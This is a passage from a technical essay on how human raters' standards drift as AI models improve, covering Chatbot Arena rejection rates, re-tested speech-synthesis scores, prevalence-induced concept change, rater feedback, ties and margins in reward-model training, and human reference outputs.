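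So if voters had started checking facts as carefully as the students did, the stronger model should have won more often. In 2024 its share didn't change while rejections rose, which suggests that higher standards mattered more than better fact-checking. The evidence is weak, because the students judged only two pairs of models, and closer reading can also reveal flaws that both answers have.

Chen and colleagues also have no record of which AI models voters used outside Arena. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over time, with a correlation of 0.99. Any other influence that grew steadily over those months, such as media coverage of AI's mistakes, would therefore fit the votes about as well as experience with better models.

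### Did standards keep pace with the models?

By August 2024, 80% of the models that voters saw were rated above every model that had been on the site in May 2023. Yet the overall rejection rate barely changed. The rejection rate for the same pairs rose by 17.8 points, so better models must have offset nearly all of the increase. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, because models must keep improving to hold their approval steady.

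More recently, models seem to have improved faster than voters' demands have risen. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's later data, reports rejection rates for battles between the top 25 models. These rates fell from about 17–20% before models learned to reason at length to about 12% after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and later to about 9%.

This is consistent with the earlier finding, because standards can rise while models improve even faster. In that case, k in the earlier formula for ratings would be below 1. But the set of top 25 models keeps changing, so these figures can't show whether voters became harsher toward the same models. Gostev says that prompts have changed a lot since the site began, and he attributes temporary increases in rejections in some fields partly to higher expectations.

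### From volunteers to paid raters

Paid raters may become harsher at a different pace from Arena's volunteers. Chiang and colleagues expected the site's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, so these users' standards may rise unusually fast. They also choose their own prompts and follow no guidelines, whereas paid raters usually have written criteria, and a lab can retrain those who depart from them. But a full-time rater reads far more answers than a typical Arena visitor, so experience could affect the rater's standards more.

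There is little direct evidence on whether raters grow harsher or something else changes. Meta's raters had stable guidelines, but Meta did not publish re-ratings of old outputs. The scientists who rated the same research idea twice became slightly more lenient, if anything. To find out, a lab would have to re-rate its own saved outputs.

Expectations can affect even paid workers' ratings, at least when people think they know which model they are using. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) paid 162 online workers to complete three tasks with one of six models. Before starting, each person read a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. On a seven-point scale, people who read the flattering description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering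 one.

Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it, even though the description didn't significantly affect the quality of the finished work. How people's ratings changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and had no significant relationship with the quality of the work.

In this experiment, praise for a particular model raised its ratings, whereas the effect proposed for Arena is that experience with better AI lowers the ratings of every older model. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding models' names from raters, but note that this works only if people can't recognize a model from its answers. Experienced raters may learn to recognize models, and could then mark down an old one for its reputation even if their standard for a good answer hadn't changed.

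## Is it recent outputs or long experience that moves the standard?

If a rater rejects an answer in June that they would have accepted in January, they may have adapted to months of better answers or be contrasting it with the last few they saw. A developer needs to know which, because the remedies differ.

Suppose contrast lowers each rating by 0.2 points for every point of quality in the previous output. In the earlier example, version 1 of the model has an average quality of 5 and version 5 has an average of 9. If raters judge the two versions in separate sessions, version 1 loses 1.0 point on average and version 5 loses 1.8, so the real gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.2 in the ratings. If the developer shuffles the versions together, the previous output has an average quality of 7 for both versions. Both then lose 1.4 points on average, and the gap in the ratings is the full 4 points.

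Shuffling the June session can't undo adaptation, because it doesn't change the scores that raters gave in January. To correct for adaptation, the developer needs anchor items.

### Speech systems in better company

Researchers who study synthetic speech have often tested the same recordings more than once. In their most common test, listeners hear one sample at a time and rate it from 1 to 5. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) combined samples from 187 systems, mostly entries in competitions held between 2008 and 2020. Some of the "systems" were recordings of real people. Each of 304 listeners rated one sample from every system. Within each competition, the systems ranked in nearly the same order as before, but their scores typically differed from the original scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

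In their 2023 study, Cooper and Yamagishi repeatedly dropped the lowest-scoring systems, about half each time, and had new listeners rate the rest. No listener took part in more than one of the new tests. The last column of the table shows the largest fall in any system's average score compared with the test of all 187 systems.

| Systems in the new test | Listeners | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
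| Top 93 | 64 | 1.05 |
| Top 46 | 64 | 1.11 |
| Top 23 | 48 | 0.89 |
| Top 11 | 24 | 1.28 |

When listeners heard only the top eleven of the 187 systems, the score of the worst of them fell by 1.28 points, from about 4.1 to 2.8. Listeners also gave these eleven many 1s, but had given them none when all 187 systems were included. This is the "rubber ruler" described earlier, which researchers also call range-equalizing bias.

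But the bias was only partial. If the test had been the listeners' only context, range-frequency theory predicts that they would have rated the worst samples near 1 and spread the rest over the scale. Instead, their scores stayed skewed toward the top, even though they had not heard the weaker systems. They presumably knew from earlier experience how bad synthetic speech can sound, so their standard reflected both that experience and the test.

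Some of the 1.28-point fall probably has other causes. The listeners in the first test were native speakers of Japanese, while those in the later tests were native speakers of English. Systems also qualified for the smallest test by scoring well in the first, so some of them had probably been lucky. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the system with the largest fall was one of these. Its score fell by 0.89 points in the test of 23 systems, and by another 0.39 when the number of systems was cut to 11. The 0.39 is a fairer estimate of the effect of being rated alongside better systems, because English speakers took both tests. But the smaller test had only 24 listeners, so some of that drop could be chance.

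### Better company or the passage of time?

Old systems also score lower when researchers test them beside modern ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) retested the best example of each older technology from a 2013 competition alongside four modern systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013, although Cooper and Yamagishi note that the ranking among them didn't change.

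Listeners could have become harsher because they had grown used to better speech over the nine years, or because they heard better speech in the test itself. The same three researchers then ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 competition. According to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the research center where two of them work, a system's score depended on both the better and the worse systems in the test. That doesn't rule out an additional effect from listeners growing used to better speech over time.

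Falling scores for a single system don't by themselves show that raters' standards have risen. Tacotron 2, a speech system, had an average score of 4.53 in its developers' 2018 report, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. A rising standard could explain the fall, but Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing the three scores isn't valid. The studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and system settings, and even different steps on the rating scale, and any of these differences could also have lowered the scores.

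A better test of time alone would keep everything else the same. Camp, Kenter and colleagues at Google came close to this in *MOS vs. AB*, repeating 113 listening tests within about a year of the originals, with the same questions and recordings. In many of the tests, listeners rated samples from only one system, so changes in the other systems being rated couldn't affect its scores. Average scores on these tests differed by only 0.015 points from the originals, with a margin of error of 0.021. Camp and colleagues chose a short period because they didn't expect speech technology to improve enough in that time to lower scores. The result shows that ratings can stay stable for months, but not that they would while the technology was improving quickly.

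The repeats also show how easily a developer could mistake chance for drift. The usual formula predicted an average difference of 0.024 points, in either direction, between a test and its repeat, but the actual average was 0.068. The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but a harsh listener lowers the score of every sample they rate. When Camp and colleagues treated each listener's ratings as a group, the prediction rose to 0.069. A developer who compares batches should do the same, because a thousand ratings from ten people contain much less information than a thousand ratings from a thousand people.

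### When bad examples become rare

In a listening test, comparing a system with better ones usually means changing which systems are in the test. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) instead kept the same range of items and changed how often each kind appeared.

In their first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other students, the mix stayed the same and their judgments hardly changed.

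The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell all at once. It also appeared when they asked people to answer consistently, with or without promising $10 to the five most consistent. By the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was larger with the request alone than with no instructions, and smaller when they also promised money. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

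Another experiment is closer to rating a chatbot's answers. People read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. When unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If raters treat bad answers in the same way, their standard could rise within a few hundred judgments as training removes the worst answers. A professional rater makes that many judgments in a matter of days.

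A developer could try to prevent this by keeping the share of bad outputs constant, but that gets expensive. If the share falls from 50% to 6%, a batch of 100 outputs needs 88 extra bad ones to bring it back to 50%. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, the paper on AI category learning mentioned earlier, describes a 2022 experiment by Levari that instead added more extreme examples of the category that was becoming rare. The shift shrank or disappeared, as range-frequency theory predicts, because the ambiguous items kept their position within the range. By analogy, adding a few terrible outputs to each batch might be a cheaper way to keep raters from marking down mediocre ones.

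The paper adds that it is unclear whether such a shift lasts or depends only on what people have just seen. The shift may not be universal, because other researchers found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

### An explanation from sequence effects

Robert Wilson proposed in 2018 that these shifts come from the influence of each item and answer on the next. As Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, set it out, the model gives the log odds that a person calls a dot blue:

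log odds = β_0 + β_f·f + β_F·F + β_C·C

Here f is the color of the current dot, F is a weighted sum of the colors of earlier dots, and C is a weighted sum of the person's earlier answers, with the most recent dots and answers weighted most. The four β terms set the person's general leaning toward "blue" and the strength of each influence. Earlier dots push the next answer away from their own color, while earlier answers make the person more likely to repeat them.

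The formula has no term for how common blue dots are. When they become rare, most of the earlier dots are purple, which makes a person more likely to call an ambiguous dot "blue". Suppose a person calls a certain dot blue half the time when the mix is balanced. If each earlier blue dot counts as 1 and each purple one as −1, the average is 0 for a balanced mix and −0.88 when 6% are blue. If the effect of earlier dots adds 0.88 to the log odds of answering "blue", the person now calls the dot blue 71% of the time. If the habit of repeating earlier answers, most of which were "not blue", subtracts 0.3, this falls to 64%.

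Devine and colleagues repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger adults and 60 older adults with an average age of about 70. The older adults' judgments shifted less in both tasks. According to the fitted model, this was partly because they were more likely to repeat their earlier answers.

Under this model, contrast and adaptation could also be the same process with a shorter or longer memory. If each item counts 90% as much as the one after it, the latest seven items have about half of the total influence, and a developer can deal with the problem by shuffling the items. If each counts 99.9% as much, the latest 693 items have about half, so the standard could carry over from one batch to the next.

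### How feedback can reverse the shift

Levari's participants did not find out whether their answers were right, which turns out to matter. Research on searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, had long found the opposite shift. When targets become rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they miss a larger share of them. In some experiments, that share rose from 10% to 30–40%.

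*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes earlier research that produced opposite shifts with the same colored dots. As blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue if they got no feedback, but fewer if they were told after every answer whether it was right. Someone who keeps hearing that "not blue" is correct learns that blue dots are rare. Without feedback, the same person might start to wonder whether they are saying "not blue" too often.

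*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. On average, people became 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none, with a margin of error nearly as large. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect of feedback given only at the end of a block, but its evidence on this came from a single publication.

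The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get the necessary data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The studies also cover visual search, where people became more reluctant to report targets even without feedback. The complete reversal comes mainly from tasks in which people sort ambiguous items into categories, such as the dot task.

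Lyu and colleagues asked people to pick out cancerous blood cells. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, people who received feedback became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous, while people without feedback changed little or not at all. Medical professionals showed the same pattern as beginners, but more weakly.

The effect of feedback also persisted after the feedback stopped. Twelve of the beginners did the task first with feedback and then without it. When the second part began, half the cells were cancerous again, but these beginners were still reluctant to call cells cancerous. This had not changed by the end of that stretch of 120 cells.

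### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labeling

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) measured how long such an effect lasts among people labeling images on a phone app. For small cash prizes, 803 people competed to decide whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, making more than 300,000 judgments in total. Each contest had 80 pictures, either 50% or 20% of them melanomas, and gave feedback either after every answer or not at all.

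After a contest with feedback, people were more reluctant to answer "melanoma" in their next contest if the earlier one had few melanomas, and less reluctant if it had many. The shifts were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, 58–69% of them were in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next contest as in the first, and it didn't depend significantly on the time between contests, which was sometimes days.

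A contest without feedback had little or no effect on the next one. This suggests that being told the right answers is enough to shift people's later judgments in a lasting way, but that what they have seen may not be. Each contest was short, though, so the study doesn't show whether thousands of unscored judgments would have a lasting effect.

Sequence effects within a session can be larger, like the drop of more than a point out of ten in Wang and Pananjady's experiment with circles. Contrast effects may also occur in text labeling. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), paid annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator felt that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is only one person's impression.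 When two annotators rescored 250 of the texts four months later, they recognized some of them but did not remember the scores they had given, which is encouraging for anyone who uses anchor items.

### Should raters get feedback?

As a model improves, raters see fewer bad outputs. Without feedback, they may gradually reject more borderline outputs, as the people who read research proposals did. Feedback after every rating could prevent this, but it could also overcorrect. If 95% of outputs are acceptable and raters keep hearing that "acceptable" was right, they may stop looking closely and miss the few answers with invented citations.

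The risk probably depends on what raters are asked. Lyu and colleagues note that concepts expand most reliably when there is no clear right answer, as when people judge whether a proposal is ethical. Raters face the same kind of question when they judge whether an answer is good enough. Checking whether a citation exists is more like searching a bag for a weapon, and raters may miss more invented citations as these become rare. The same raters could therefore become harsher about overall quality and laxer about rare factual errors.

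Feedback needs a source of right answers. For a citation, a developer can check whether the cited paper exists. For overall quality, raters can practice on expert-scored outputs, as essay examiners do. If feedback teaches raters how often to expect bad outputs, the mix of outputs in these practice sessions matters. Wolfe's results suggest that raters who practice on a set in which half the outputs are bad will later reject more than raters who practice on a set in which 20% are bad. A developer who builds each new practice set from the latest model's outputs would lower the share of bad ones each time, and the practice itself could make raters more lenient. Using the same mix in every practice set avoids this.

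Practice can also reduce missed errors. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched through long stretches with few targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with many targets and feedback. These people stayed more willing to report targets during the long stretches. A developer could give raters a short practice session full of invented citations before a batch that probably has few.

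### Why Arena voters ignore the last battle

On Chatbot Arena, the strength of the models a person has just seen seems to make no difference to how harshly they judge the next pair. The site picks models at random, so some voters see a strong pair just before a given frozen pair, and others see a weak one. If contrast affected their judgment, voters who had just seen the strong pair would reject the frozen pair more often. Chen and colleagues found that each additional 100 Elo points in the better of the two previous models changed the rate of "both are bad" votes by −0.11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.18. When they compared only votes by the same person, the change was −0.25 points, so a strong previous pair made people slightly milder.

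The association with the general level of the models is far larger. For every 100 points by which the average model on the site improved from month to month, rejections of the same frozen pairs rose by 7.32 points. The effect of the previous battle, at the top of its margin of error, is 0.07 points, or about 1% of that. If voters' standards came from a fading memory of their battles on the site, about the last 70 battles would make up half of that memory, but the average voter has fewer than four recorded votes. So if experience with better models caused the rise, most of that experience must have come from outside the site, which fits the finding that newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Other influences that grew over the same months could also explain the rise.

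Differences in design could explain why recent items affect judgments so much in the laboratory and so little on Arena. Laboratory participants judged hundreds of items in about an hour, whereas an Arena voter's previous battle could have been days earlier. The dots varied in only one way, and the speech samples were all judged on how good the voice sounded, so each item was easy to compare with the one before. Arena voters write a new prompt for each battle, and having read a brilliant poem is little help in deciding how good a piece of code should be. They also see two answers at once, and may compare each answer with the other more than with anything they remember.

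Contrast might also be present but hidden. In Wilson's model, people's judgments shift away from the items they saw earlier but toward their own earlier judgments. A voter who has just seen a strong pair has probably just accepted an answer, so a tendency to repeat that verdict would make them more lenient while contrast made them harsher, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers could check this by also adjusting for the voter's previous verdict.

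Paid raters are more like the laboratory participants than Arena's voters are, because they judge many outputs in a row, often of the same kind. Contrast could therefore affect paid raters even if it doesn't affect Arena's voters, so a developer should shuffle outputs from different versions whenever possible, as well as re-rating old ones.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two causes. Some people would use a stronger AI model and others a weaker one for similar tasks, and then everyone would rate the same saved pairs of answers. They would rate the pairs again after a week in which everyone used the same models. If the people who had used the stronger model were harsher only in the first ratings, the cause would be contrast with the outputs they had just seen. If they were still harsher after the week, their standard would have adapted.

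## What happens to comparisons when the outputs are almost equally good?

When raters compare two outputs, a standard that applies equally to both doesn't affect which one they prefer, but they still have to see a difference between the two. That gets harder as a model improves, because more pairs consist of two good answers.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's raters wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and chose the better one. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". They made more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. From batch to batch, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings grew sharply, while the share of "significantly better" ratings shrank.

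Close pairs were also harder for the reward model. The table shows how often the final helpfulness reward model predicted the raters' choices on its own test set, where guessing would give 50%.

| Raters' strength of preference | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% |

Touvron and colleagues report that raters, too, agreed with each other less on similar pairs.

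A reward model can therefore seem to get worse just because the mix of pairs has changed. Suppose an early batch has 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its pairs in the four categories, from strongest to weakest, and a late batch has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With the accuracies in the table, the same reward model would be right about 70% of the time on the early batch and 62% on the late one.

### How many votes a small difference needs

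Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between two outputs determines p, the chance that a rater picks the better one. For the majority to favor the better output with a probability of about 97.5%, the number of independent votes has to be roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Score difference | Chance that one rater picks the better output | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14 |
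| 0.5 | 62% | 60 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 170 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,500 |

Halving a small difference between two outputs roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. The same is true of differences between whole models, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that it takes thousands of judgments to tell apart the most closely matched pairs on Chatbot Arena.

A lab doesn't need 1,500 votes on every pair to train a reward model, because training pools evidence from many pairs. If 1,500 pairs all differ in the same small way, one vote on each is about as informative as 1,500 votes on one pair.

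Comparisons also don't cancel out changes in what raters value, and these changes are more likely to reverse the result when a pair is close. Suppose such a change moves every score difference by 0.2 toward the weaker output. An output that led by 1 still wins, with 69% of the votes instead of 73%, but one that led by 0.1 drops from 52.5% to 47.5% and loses.

### Why raters tie or disagree more often

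Ties and disagreements can increase because the outputs are closer in quality, raters have different tastes, or the raters are tired or have changed. A lab can separate these causes by repeating some comparisons.

| Cause | One rater judges the same new pair twice | Raters judge old pairs again |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | The rater often changes their choice | Results stay about the same |
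| Different tastes | The rater usually repeats their choice, even when others disagree | Results stay about the same |
| Tired or changed raters | A tired rater is less consistent than before | Ties increase or winners change |

There is some evidence that raters agree less when outputs are similar in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared six AI systems, several of them close in quality. Agreement between raters rose substantially when the analysis included only three systems, one strong, one average and one weak.

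Raters may also disagree with themselves on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

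Taste also seems to matter, especially for creative work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared stories by closely matched frontier models. Their agreement was only 0.070, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rater chose reasoning models, which reason before they answer, 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them overall in only 36.7% of comparisons. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to raters weighting qualities differently, because each rater's scores for particular qualities helped predict that rater's overall choice. But the same pattern would appear if raters picked a favorite first and then scored its qualities to match.

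Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. Differences in taste would explain the lower agreement on the arts, but those reports may also have been closer in quality.

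Such disagreements may not change how raters rank models overall. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two groups of raters disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked six models in the same order. Because a reward model learns from the individual pairs, two groups that produce the same ranking could still train different reward models.

The Llama 2 data can't show how much changes in the raters contributed to Meta's trend, because Meta also hired more raters and asked for more complex prompts as the campaign went on. In Chatbot Arena data, Chen and colleagues found almost no change over time in the share of ties between pairs of unchanged models, which suggests that Meta's trend came mainly from outputs becoming more similar. This evidence is imperfect because Arena's voters are volunteers. Rejections also rose, so ties did grow as a share of the remaining votes.

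### Equal quality and similar answers

Two outputs can be equally good without being alike. The distinction matters because near-copies and very different outputs lead to different kinds of votes.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared votes between related models with votes between unrelated ones, using Arena data from 2023–2024 and from 2025. In the earlier data, voters chose no winner in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% between different sizes of one generation, and 35% between unrelated models. But when voters did choose, they favored the better of two related models more consistently than the models' overall scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes with a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. The 2025 results were in the same direction but less certain.

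A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters choose based on the few remaining differences. When answers differ in many ways, a voter's taste has more influence. Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that different kinds of voters or prompts also produce the pattern.

The prompt can make answers similar too. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Any competent model can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question may be nearly identical.

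Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' overall ratings had little effect on ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by contrast, reports that ties are more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin.

The two results may be compatible. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes that Tang and colleagues studied, which is about the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the log that Chen and colleagues used. The draws in Tang and colleagues' data therefore probably include "both are bad" votes, and two models with very different ratings can both fail on a hard prompt. A pattern that is clear in the averages for pairs of models can also be faint in individual votes.

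### Adding a margin

A lab can use the raters' strength of preference to tell the reward model how far apart two scores should be. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the score difference in the training loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected − m))))

In the larger of two settings that Meta tested, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, training without a margin pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, out of a maximum of 1. With a margin of 3, the strength is 0.88.

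The larger margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues warn could affect reinforcement learning. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

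### Leaving out close pairs

For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which raters called the chosen response "significantly better" or "better", and discarded the rest.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on all the data, used it to score every pair, then trained another without the pairs whose two outputs had close scores. The smaller dataset produced better reward models and better final models in tests with three open models. Keeping the close pairs and labeling them more thoroughly would be expensive, because by the paper's calculation a lab would need about 97 judgments of an evenly matched pair to estimate its win rate to within 10 percentage points.

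As outputs become more similar, a lab that discards close pairs throws away a growing share of the judgments it paid for. The reward model also gets fewer examples of outputs that deserve similar scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for video, points out that the plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied outputs quite different scores. The video generator can then learn to optimize for a difference that people don't see. To prevent this, *SoliReward* adds ties between two good videos to its training data.

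Another weakness of margins and filters based on raters' labels is that a label like "significantly better" is itself an absolute judgment, because raters must decide how large a difference is significant. Suppose they first use the label for quality differences above 2, and later only for those above 3. A pair with a difference of 2.5 would then get a margin of 3 in an early batch and 2 in a late one, although neither output has changed. If the threshold for "better" also rose, a lab that filters as Meta did would discard pairs it used to keep.

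Strength labels still contain information. In an audit of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when some raters had stronger preferences, another rater was more likely to agree with them. Meta's margins treat the steps between labels as equal, but the audit didn't establish that they are. To check for drift, a lab could have raters judge old pairs again and compare both the winners and the strength labels with the original ones.

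### Modeling ties

A lab can also let raters call a tie and include ties in the statistical model. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that raters choose a winner only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, α. If d is the score difference s_A − s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With α at 1.1, raters call a tie on about half of all equally good pairs. If A is better by 1, A wins 47.5% of the time, B wins 10.9%, and raters call a tie in the other 41.6%.

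The threshold is another standard that can drift. If α rises to 1.5, ties on this pair increase to about 55%, although the outputs haven't changed. The comparisons alone are enough to measure this change, unlike a rise in the standard for acceptance. The log odds of A winning are d − α, and those of B winning are −d − α. Half the difference between them gives d, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives α. A lab could therefore estimate α separately for each batch if it has enough votes and the model fits. The wide range of tie rates in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* suggests that thresholds also vary between raters, so the lab may need an estimate for each rater too.

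Forcing raters to choose hides changes in how readily they would call a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that if raters pick at random when they would rather call a tie, the plain Bradley-Terry model underestimates the differences between outputs. In an example where the true difference is 1, the model estimates 0.77 when α, which represents raters' tendency to call ties, is 1.1, and 0.62 when α is 1.5. A lab could therefore conclude that its model's outputs were becoming more alike when raters had only become more reluctant to choose.

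Whether a lab can safely drop ties depends on which model of ties is right. In the Davidson model (1970), the odds of A winning rather than B depend only on the score difference, so dropping ties causes no bias. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, dropping ties from the first example makes the score difference of 1 appear as 1.47.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues used the Davidson model and added adjustments for related models. The adjustments improved predictions slightly, and almost all of the improvement was in predicting ties.

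There is less evidence that modeling ties improves training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on translation and summarization. Adding nearly equal pairs to ordinary DPO as if they had clear winners made the results worse, but adding them to versions based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models did not. However, automatic scores, rather than people, determined which pairs counted as ties. Liu and colleagues also found a benefit, using ties labeled by AI models.

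A rater may also call two outputs equal when each is better in a different way, such as when one edited image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) turns such a tie into two training examples, one that each image wins. In a reward model with a single overall score, these opposite labels only pull the two images' scores together, so the extra information is useful only if the model can represent the qualities separately.

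### Choosing pairs that raters can tell apart

A lab can also try to collect fewer close pairs. For both Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta paired responses from different models, and it made prompts more complex as its models improved. Tang and colleagues' findings support removing very easy prompts, but they found draws about equally common at all higher difficulty levels. Making hard prompts harder may therefore not reduce ties, and if both models fail, raters may reject both answers.

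Using pairs that differ more also has a drawback. Raters can easily choose between the current model and a much older one, but their votes mostly reflect improvements the current model has already made. Later in training, the reward model has to rank outputs of the current model, which are often close in quality. A lab should test the reward model on these close pairs too, since its accuracy will be higher on distinct pairs than on close ones.

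A lab should compare a new version directly with the last one to find out whether it is better. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes with a clear winner were enough to estimate the win rate between related models with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce the error further. But estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes were simulated.

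## Can human-written work still serve as the fixed reference?

Reference outputs are answers and recordings made by people that developers use to judge a model's work. They stay the same while the model improves and raters' standards move. If raters compare every version of the model with the same reference outputs, a shift in their general standard cancels out, and the model's win rate shows its progress. Developers can also train a model to imitate reference outputs or use them to mark the top of a rating scale. Each of these three uses becomes a problem once the model's work is better than the reference.

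### Examples to imitate

Developers usually train a model to reproduce human-written answers before they collect comparisons. This makes the model more likely to produce the human text, even when it could have produced something better. If the model's own answers have an average quality of 7 and the human-written ones average 6, imitation can make the model worse.

Meta came close to this point in 2023 with Llama 2. The team collected 27,540 handwritten examples, then compared people's answers with the model's on 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive. The manual check was small, but it led the team to put more effort into having people compare answers. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write.

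Llama 2 then learned partly from its own outputs. The team had the model write several answers to a prompt, then trained it to imitate the one that the reward model scored highest. The example it imitated therefore depended on the raters' earlier judgments. At first, each version learned only from the previous version's outputs, and the third version got worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best outputs of all earlier versions fixed the problem.

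### Opponents to beat

A win rate can't exceed 100%, so improvements become harder to see as a model's lead over a fixed opponent grows. The table shows this under the Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives the approximate number of votes needed to measure the lead to within 50 Elo points.

| Lead in Elo points | Win rate | Win rate after gaining 100 more points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
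| 0 | 50% | 64% | 190 |
| 200 | 76% | 85% | 250 |
| 400 | 91% | 95% | 560 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 4,700 |

Once the current model nearly always beats human answers, a frozen earlier model is a closer match for it. The frozen model can also answer new prompts, whereas someone has to write a new human answer for each one. When the current model gets too far ahead of the frozen one, the lab can freeze a newer model and compare the two frozen models. Repeating this builds a chain of versions like the one described earlier.

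Because errors add up along the ladder, the lab has to decide how far apart to place the steps. Suppose it has 1,000 votes to measure a true gap of 800 points and divides them equally among the steps. The last column shows the average result if raters choose at random in 5% of comparisons and the lab doesn't correct for it.

| Steps | Win rate at each step | Margin of error (points) | Measured gap with 5% random votes |
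|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | ±109 | 579 |
| 2 | 91% | ±75 | 722 |
| 4 | 76% | ±101 | 751 |
| 8 | 64% | ±179 | 758 |

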